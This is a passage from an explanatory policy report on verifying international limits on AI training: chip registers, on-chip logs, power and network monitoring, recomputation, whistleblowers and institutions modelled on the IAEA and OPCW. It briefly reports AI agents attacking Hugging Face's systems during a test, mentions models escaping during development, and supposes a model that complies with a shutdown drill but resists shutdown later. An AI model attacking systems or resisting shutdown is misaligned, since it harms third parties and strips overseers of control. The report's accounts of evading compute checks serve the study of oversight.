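| Have people approve key decisions | A signed and dated record | Internal auditors, inspectors, staff | Whether the person understood the decision and was free to refuse |

The victim of an incident may disclose it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, nobody outside the company would have known there was anything to report. Human approval leaves the weakest evidence, as it does in the armed forces.

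A cap on training leaves the most physical evidence, and researchers have studied it most. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate body from the AI Panel, defines AI verification more broadly. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board's definition also covers what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Counting the hardware puts an upper bound on how many hidden models there could be, which testing can't do.

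### Why start with the chips?

Inspectors could account for AI chips with less intrusion than for training algorithms or electricity, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Anyone with access to an algorithm can copy it onto a drive and carry it out in a pocket. Electricity is easier to measure, but it has many uses besides AI. The chips also come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, and that three firms supply the fast memory they need.

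The disadvantage of monitoring hardware is that it shows how much someone can compute but very little about what they are computing. As Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a model for social benefit needs the same equipment as a model for criminals.

The amount of computation in a training run follows a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

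Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. If a model sends each token through only part of its network, only that part's parameters count. The unit for these operations is the FLOP (floating-point operation).

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The training takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. In a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Each chip then completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so the company needs about 146,000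 chips to finish in that time.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume one kilowatt per chip, for a total of 146 megawatts. A common estimate for a run of this size is 200 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible once servers, network and cooling are included. The run would therefore need roughly 150 to 200 megawatts. Newer chips or less precise arithmetic would reduce the power needed. The company could also use fewer chips for longer, but with 10,000 chips the run would take four years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

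An inspector can check one calculation against the other. If the company declares a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only 24 per cent of what 146,000 chips can do in 100 days, so the inspector can ask how the company used the remaining capacity.

### What would an outsider notice?

A data centre with 146,000 chips would be hard to miss in satellite images because of its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, even 10,000 chips, which fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that are very unusual on a building that small. They cite an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. An analyst could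 not tell from the images whether the chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

The power company would see a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. The company could therefore direct an inspector to a site but couldn't tell her what it was used for. If the site generated its own electricity, the company might not see it at all.

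No complete register exists of who bought the chips and where they are supposed to be, but the research organisation Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unexplained. A million chips would be enough for almost seven simultaneous runs like the one in the example.

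Most unexplained chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into. But Baker and colleagues observe that a government that wanted to cheat would choose the weakest part of the system. If it can hide a cluster of chips, careful inspection of the declared ones won't stop it from cheating.

### Registering and locating chips

In a chip register, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every owner would report when the chip was sold, moved or destroyed. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to confirm they were where their owners said. This would need little new technology for chips that have not yet left the factory. It would also reveal relatively few secrets. The location of a data centre could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

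Chips can also help confirm their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key built into it, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates this method as harder to fake than satellite positioning reported by the owner.

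Manufacturers could introduce the method through a software update. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but the same equipment could support an international register.

The main weakness of a chip register is that governments would have to find the chips already sold, and owners with something to hide would not report them. Even a complete register would not show how the chips are used.

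### Sending inspectors

An inspector in a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and examine records of large training runs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe periodic visits, short-notice visits when a violation is suspected, and inspectors stationed permanently on site. They judge that the expertise already exists and that governments mainly need to decide which standards inspectors should apply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that generous physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that isn't ready.

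This is the main reason to think two governments could start quickly if they wanted to. Secrecy is also hardest to protect here. A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a few drives, and an inspector who learned how a rival trains its models could not unlearn it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. The team's institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal scheme as one in which each side can see that the other follows the rules while both keep their most important secrets. One of the team's ideas, which Baker and colleagues cite, is to physically isolate volunteer auditors after they have seen sensitive material. That might work for a handful of people, though it would be hard to find volunteers.

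As a less intrusive option, Shavit suggested taking servers to a neutral site after removing their storage, so that foreign inspectors never enter the data centre. But the more a host limits access, the less an inspector can check beyond the number of machines. Staff may know that an inspector is coming, and they can change or delete software much faster than they can move thousands of chips.

### Logs on the chip

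Shavit's own proposal was to have chips keep evidence of their work until an inspector arrived. It has three steps:

1. At random moments the chip's built-in software pauses it briefly, copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
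3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks the developer to show which run produced each one. She has caught a violation if the record reveals a forbidden run, or if the developer has no record that fits.

The inspector needs to examine surprisingly few chips. If a share *q* of all chips hold an incriminating fingerprint, the chance that *n* random inspections miss every one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the developer, she therefore needs

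*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *q*)

If the limit is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, as Shavit assumes, the cheat spreads the run over a year with the chips at full speed, the run would occupy about 15,900 of the world's 20.2 million chips. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors look at the past month, 95 per cent of the chips used in the run would hold evidence. That makes *q* about 0.00075 and *n* about 3,100 inspections a year, which four inspectors could carry out at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips each.

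Lower compute limits require far more inspectors. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The calculation covers the detection only of runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the developer exceeded the limit. It also assumes that every chip is registered and keeps accurate logs.

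Chip makers already sell some of the necessary features. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. In principle, then, on-chip reporting could reveal very little of what developers want to keep secret.

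The features might not survive an attack by a government. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in similar Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed themselves down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and miners got round the limit within about a year. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

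Chips that report violations could also be built to shut down, and a rival able to trigger the shutdown could use it as a weapon. A government would need to trust that rival a great deal to fill its data centres with such chips. One proposed safeguard is to require approval from several parties before anyone can disable a chip.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

Inspectors who don't trust a chip can install their own devices next to it. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and a secured computer checks whether the sample fits the declared work. Training produces a recognisable traffic pattern because the chips must keep exchanging updates, whereas chips that run finished models need to exchange much less data.

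*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster in a form both sides could trust. The device is so far a schematic design, and the paper does not address hidden clusters. Taps that capture all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign neighbouring hardware. Taps further from the chips capture less, and encryption can defeat them if the operator doesn't share the keys.

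A tap can also be used to spy. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design and take random samples apart to check that nothing has been added. They think an accurate system might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean manufacturing millions of them.

Sensors that measure only power, temperature or similar quantities reveal less. In Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a program uses readings the chip already supplies to classify whether the chip is training a model, without looking at the weights or the data. The operator could falsify readings from its own machines, so the paper recommends combining several levels of measurement with tamper-resistant hardware.

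Researchers are beginning to test such checks against operators who cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, some of them made while training was hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving a model. This is a much better test than checking whether a program can tell training from serving when both are declared honestly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses a few physical limits to derive an upper bound on how much hidden computation is possible for a given power reading.

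A small error in reported chip use could hide a large training run. Suppose the operator of the 146,000 chips reports running them at 30 per cent of their top speed when the true figure was 40. Over 100 days, the difference is 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a training run above California's threshold. An inspector would have to disprove the 30 per cent figure from power readings, which are only a rough guide to how many operations the chips performed. Baker and colleagues therefore consider external sensors most useful where a small undeclared share would do little harm.

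### Running part of the work again

An AI inspector wouldn't need to repeat a whole training run, just as a tax inspector doesn't recalculate every line of a company's accounts. She could pick random segments, start each from the version of the model saved at that point, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. To repeat 1 per cent of the example run in 100 days, she would need about 1,460 chips of her own, which would be expensive for an agency but a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run.

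Even an honest repetition may give a slightly different answer, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can accumulate until a correct run fails to match. If the inspector tolerates small mismatches, the developer gains some room to hide things in them.

There has been real progress on this for inference, the running of a finished model:

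- *DiFR* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the mismatches look like ordinary rounding or like a different model or setting.
- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, with no change to the software that runs them. The inspector must know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the work was divided and how many requests the chip handled at once.
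- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a few random parts of a computation and needs milliseconds where earlier cryptographic methods took minutes. In return, it gives strong evidence and not proof that every step was right.

Training is harder to check because it takes much longer and each step depends on the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The provider records the inputs and outputs of selected blocks of the computation, and a customer can recompute a block inside a protected area of a chip. This is useful progress, but fine-tuning is a small job compared with a frontier training run, and a provider that cheats has less to fear from a customer than it would from a foreign government.

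Repeating a computation to check it requires the weights, code and data, so it exposes more information than any other technical method unless both sides secure the computer. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster, not yet built, that the inspecting side would supply and guard. The inspected side would control everything that leaves the room, perhaps letting out only a "yes" or "no".

The method also confirms only that the developer did the work it declared. A company could accurately declare one run and hide another, and only a count of its chips and their activity would show that the declaration was incomplete. A developer might also forge a record of work it never did, and researchers haven't yet found tests that catch every forgery.

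### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence gathering is the most readily available method because governments already collect intelligence on each other's technology. They can use satellite images and intercepted messages, check customs records for a surge in chip imports, and trace large payments to suppliers. The government being monitored doesn't have to consent, and it can't choose which of its secrets are exposed.

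The evidence is hard to use because, as Wasil and colleagues note, an agency often can't reveal its source, so other countries have to take its word. Smaller states would depend on the agencies of larger ones. Baker and colleagues see rivalry as a partial solution, since a third country that trusts neither the United States nor China might still trust each of them to watch the other. But one rival might falsely accuse the other, and the third country would find it hard to tell.

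Staff can also reveal violations. At least 287 people contributed to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to lists the companies published. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a serious violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it, compared with 18 per cent for a team of 20. Independence is a generous assumption, because fear of the same employer or government can silence everyone at once. Even so, someone planning to cheat would have reason to keep the team small and choose its members carefully.

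Inspectors can also interview employees separately about an agreed list of subjects and compare their answers. Interviews need little technology, and they expose few secrets if the list is narrow. Their value depends on how well employees can lie. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help but recommend against developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Whistleblowers come forward by choice, so they need protection and perhaps a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their evidence leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. A government determined to hide a violation could block its citizens from contacting a foreign inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular meetings in person. If an employee is scheduled to meet the inspector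 every three months, attending doesn't identify him as a whistleblower.

The channels that governments promised in the Paris Call could become part of such a system, but staff would have to trust them. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October is a poor start to building that trust, whoever was right. Automation is a longer-term problem because if AI models do more of the research, a company needs fewer people who could report violations. Baker and colleagues mention that the models could be trained to report violations, but a company that planned to cheat would presumably remove that behaviour first.

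People can also expose tricks that defeat the technical methods. A government that wanted to alter a chip's design, for example, would need help from engineers at the factory, who could report it. This is why Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of checks. They found no unsolvable problem in the technical layers, but they expect that cheaters could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper is a working draft without formal peer review. The field has also had little funding, and they count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading design of secure monitoring hardware. At $30,000 each, the chips for the example run would cost about a thousand times as much.

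### When the same model needs fewer chips

These checks work best while dangerous models need enormous amounts of computation, but the amount needed is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a fixed cap becomes looser in effect over time. At the low end of those estimates, a company that stays under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model a year from now that would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. After three years, it could build one that would need 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is 27 times the cap.

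The same trend reduces the size of the site a developer needs. The example run now needs 146,000 H100 chips. The following table shows how long it would take until a model of equal ability could be trained at smaller sites, if the developer still used H100s for 100 days. The site descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | Power | What the site looks like | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 60-fold a year |
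|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre, difficult to conceal | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A modest building with strikingly large cooling equipment | 2 years 5 months | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 years 6 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 years 8 months | 21 months |

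Satellites become unreliable somewhere below the second row of the table. Better chips would bring the dates forward. The dates vary so widely that a government planning inspections wouldn't know whether the methods for finding hidden sites would start to fail in eight months or in more than two years. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors can't rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is actively hiding it.

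Some proposed treaties would set limits that are hard to verify. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, while reaching 10²⁴ in the same time takes about 290. Satellites won't help find so few chips, so a government that wants the lower limit has to rely on the register and on informants.

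A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using much more compute when the model answers a question. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. *Beyond Training* also found that the legal thresholds it reviewed count only training compute and impose no duties for what happens afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so a cap on training would not have stopped them.

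Training might not require a large site. If the company in the example spread its chips over 100 places, each would hold about 1,460 and need roughly 2 megawatts. Training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, but researchers are getting better at it. Inspectors searching for suspicious buildings would struggle to find sites this small. A register would still help, since someone has to buy all 146,000 chips. Whistleblowers would help too, since more people would work at 100 sites than at one.

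### Can the checks keep up?

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve. At the slower rate of improvement, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year to hold ability constant. But after a few years, university laboratories and ordinary businesses would need permission for work that nobody thought dangerous when the rule began, and the number of inspections would grow.

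Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling cap to weaken chip registration and the monitoring of declared sites much less than it weakens the search for hidden sites. If governments register every new chip from the factory onwards, they have to find only the old ones, which gradually wear out and become outdated. This is a reason to start a register early, even before anyone has agreed on a cap, because every chip sold unregistered adds to the number inspectors might have to look for later.

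Governments could also try to slow the fall itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need chips to develop and test more efficient methods, so limiting chips might slow those discoveries. But such limits would stop useful research as well as dangerous research, and they wouldn't prevent improvements that need very little computation. For models already in use, inspectors could apply network taps and repeated samples to large-scale inference as well as training. That would cover a company that runs hundreds of thousands of agents, but not someone who runs one dangerous model on a few machines.

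*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) casts doubt on relying on compute controls. Its model predicts diminishing returns from ever larger training runs, so developers with little money would eventually build systems nearly as capable as the leaders', whatever governments did about total compute. Governments would then have to monitor far more developers or control something other than compute.

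How much this matters depends on the danger that a cap is meant to prevent. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, a small computer will eventually be enough, and counting chips will not stop it. If the danger comes from the newest and least understood models, the largest training runs will probably still produce most of them first, and inspectors can find those runs. Shavit and Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second case. For the first, Baker and colleagues argue that verification can only provide time to prepare defences, such as better protection against cyberattacks, before the ability spreads. In the example, that time might be eight months or two and a half years, and governments would have to use it to prepare the defences.

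## Who would set the rules and enforce them?

Inspectors who count chips or read training records need an employer, a legal right to enter the building and somebody to report to. No international organisation provides any of these. Accascina (2026) pointed out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs.

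The leaders who signed the Call for Control want UN members to explore creating an institution with three functions, but they did not specify its powers or budget. The estimates below are rough and assume that the institution would resemble existing bodies that do similar work.

| Function | Powers | Staff | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Adopt common texts, which governments then make compulsory | Dozens of engineers and lawyers | Test results and incident reports | Several million euros a year |
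| Enable verification | Enter sites, demand records, publish findings | Hundreds of inspectors and analysts | Data centres, chip records, unreleased models | 100 million euros a year or more |
| Convene states | Call a meeting without asking anyone's permission | A small team on duty at all hours | Developers' own threshold assessments, as soon as they exist | Several million euros a year, if others do the testing |

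Money is the smallest obstacle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends about 150 million euros a year on nuclear safeguards in some 190 states, around 4 per cent of the price of the chips for one large training run. Staff would be harder to find, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can usually earn much more by building one.

Convening states is harder than it looks, because an institution can't call a meeting about a model it hasn't heard of, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra by choice. How verification would work depends on what the leaders meant by "enable". The institution might send its own inspectors or only approve the methods that national inspectors use. Approving methods would cost far less and expose fewer trade secrets. But knowing that American inspectors had followed an approved method would do little to reassure a Chinese official who distrusts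 them.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred a similar body within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, according to enikos.gr.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. Most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The checks have four steps:

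1. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it, and reports any changes.
2. Each plant keeps accounts. The opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal the closing stock.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. Seals and cameras reveal whether anyone has moved anything between visits.
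4. The agency reports whether it can account for everything. If it can't, its board of 35 governments can find that the state has broken its agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50, so it should have 510. If the inspectors find 503, the missing 7 kilograms are almost a significant quantity, but the cause might be theft or imprecise measurement. In a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore can't rely on accounts alone, and also uses evidence from the seals and cameras.

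Accounts also omit material that a government has never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but only in states that accept it. The agency can also request a special inspection when it considers its information insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, but it can't force a government to admit inspectors. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

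### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers critics who call AI intangible by arguing that only the finished model is, since developing it takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Inspectors could account for chips much as they do for nuclear material, counting factory output as deliveries in and scrapped chips as shipments out.

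Records of chips wouldn't show what a model can do. A nuclear inspector can measure a sample without being able to design a centrifuge, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that someone who verifies a model's capabilities needs abilities comparable to the model's own. METR ran into this problem when it used one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read the agents' transcripts.

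The significant quantity is also based on physics, so eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as they are now. But the computation needed for a given AI ability falls every year, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and its members could reopen the argument over where to set it each time.

Nuclear diplomacy is also slow. Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz became public in August 2002, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Critics surveyed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) doubt that institutions could keep pace with AI. They also point to the large role of private companies and the lack of a shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments seem to agree more about AI's dangers than they did when that survey appeared, since the United States and China now have an incident channel, but they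 are still a long way from agreeing to admit inspectors.

The biggest difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is who would have to submit to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the sites those countries offer. Its full safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI developers work in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to begin with the countries that already have the dangerous technology. The IAEA's record shows that international inspectors can measure and report accurately, but it provides little evidence that great powers would let them in.

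### Chemical plants, airlines and banks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is better evidence on that point. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the United States, China and Russia the same duties as every other member, and OPCW inspectors visit private factories that have trade secrets to protect.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A suspected government therefore needs broad support on the council to block a visit, whereas a single country can block a treaty in Geneva. Governments accepted this partly because the inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

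An AI agency could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule for challenge inspections, but the convention's timetable would be too slow. A government has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. A factory can't easily remove all traces of a nerve agent in that time, but an engineer can delete a model in minutes. Challenge inspections are also politically awkward, and no member has ever requested one.

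In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments rather than airlines. It checks whether a country's regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to keep its airlines safe, and publishes serious failings. ICAO can't ground a plane, but other countries can act on its findings. After an audit found serious failings at Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes. Thailand reformed its system, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

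In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI. Members would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. The organisation would need far fewer inspectors than one that examined every developer, and national agencies would keep the most sensitive secrets. But it would need a competent national regulator to audit in each country, and the US government still has no general power to block a dangerous model.

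Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members agree on rules without a treaty, assess one another and list countries that fall short. Banks then treat business with those countries as risky.

| Body | Talks or first proposal | Text agreed | In force | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | First inspections in the 1960s; all material in treaty states from the 1970s |
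| ICAO | November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | Compulsory audits from January 1999 |
| OPCW | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | From 1997 |
| Financial Action Task Force | July 1989 | April 1990 | No treaty | From the early 1990s |

Diplomats wrote the aviation convention in five weeks, near the end of a war that had left the United States with most of the world's transport aircraft, but compulsory audits didn't begin for another 54 years. Chemical-weapons inspectors started work within weeks of their convention taking effect, because diplomats had already spent more than a decade settling the details. Governments in a hurry would do better to copy the Financial Action Task Force, which had its first rules in nine months. However, the G7 countries dominated world finance in 1990, which gave banks elsewhere good reason to follow those rules, and without China they don't dominate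 AI in the same way.

### What existing bodies could do now

Guterres has given states a year to agree on a framework. A new treaty organisation is unlikely to be working by then, so bodies that already have staff would take the first steps.

The most useful of these is the network of government institutes that test AI. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES.

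By July 2025 the members had held three joint testing exercises. In one, they ran the same safety tests on two openly available models in ten languages, and in the latest they tested agents. They wanted to find out whether institutes using the same method would get the same result, not to approve or reject the models. This work is slow, but without it governments have little reason to trust each other's tests.

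The network could run the public repository of test results that the Paris Call's signatories promised, but it has no power to enter a laboratory. The British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't get the same assurance. They could get some of it quickly if the two institutes published a short, standard summary of each test. But developers would have to agree, and a frank summary might reveal to attackers where a model's defences are weak.

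Standards organisations can already write common rules. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI risks, and private auditors certify companies against it. American and Chinese experts sit on the responsible committee. The standard mostly describes how a company should organise its work and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company could follow it carefully and still build a dangerous model.

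International standards can still gain legal weight through trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical rules on international standards where relevant ones exist. A country that barred a model for failing an international safety test could therefore defend itself against a complaint of protectionism more easily than one that used its own test.

A private body might move faster. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would make up most of its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model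 would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the plan.

This would give the Accord's signatories a common judge, which they lack. But 30 days is less than the six weeks Transluce has for its first study of OpenAI's models, and a test before release comes too late for models that escape during development. TechCentral also noted that Hassabis didn't explain how a body anchored in the United States would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

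### Proposed red lines

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. The French AI safety centre CeSIA organised it with The Future Society and others (CeSIA, 2025). The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. They gave examples, such as control of nuclear weapons and uncontrolled self-replication, but left governments to decide the final list. With a few weeks left, governments have not adopted such an agreement.

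A ban on an AI behaviour, such as self-replication, is harder to apply than a ban on something people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons. A developer can promise that its model won't copy itself without permission, but nobody can yet prove this in advance. Regulators would have to choose between punishing the developer after a model has done so and prohibiting any model that is able to.

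A year after the Red Lines call, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect put a narrower demand to the General Assembly. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. Companies already have thresholds for recursive self-improvement, but they set them, measure against them and judge the results themselves. The signatories want governments to turn these into one threshold that independent experts verify. Developers would have to show an authority with legal powers that their models are safe, including models they use only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish without permission. Governments would also prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed.

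The statement doesn't specify the threshold, which is the hardest part. A company can easily manipulate the share of research that AI leads by changing what counts as leading. The speed of progress is closer to the actual concern, but METR could only estimate that Anthropic's was between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier rate. If the legal limit were double the earlier rate, that estimate wouldn't show whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

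It might be easier to regulate the conditions under which a company automates research. In July, participants at a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts recommended preventing fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. An inspector could test the ability to halt an automated research project with a timed shutdown drill. A model might stop during a drill and resist shutdown later, but two inspectors could at least agree on how long the shutdown took.

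Twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, made similar suggestions in a paper that Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) summarised. Companies would use a uniform method to report how much of their research they had automated. Independent inspectors could work permanently at the largest developers, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The researchers also want tools for halting particular AI research jobs in a data centre, so that a company could stop the risky work while still serving its customers.

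The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could continue without catastrophic risk, but people could keep using today's safe systems. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same main idea.

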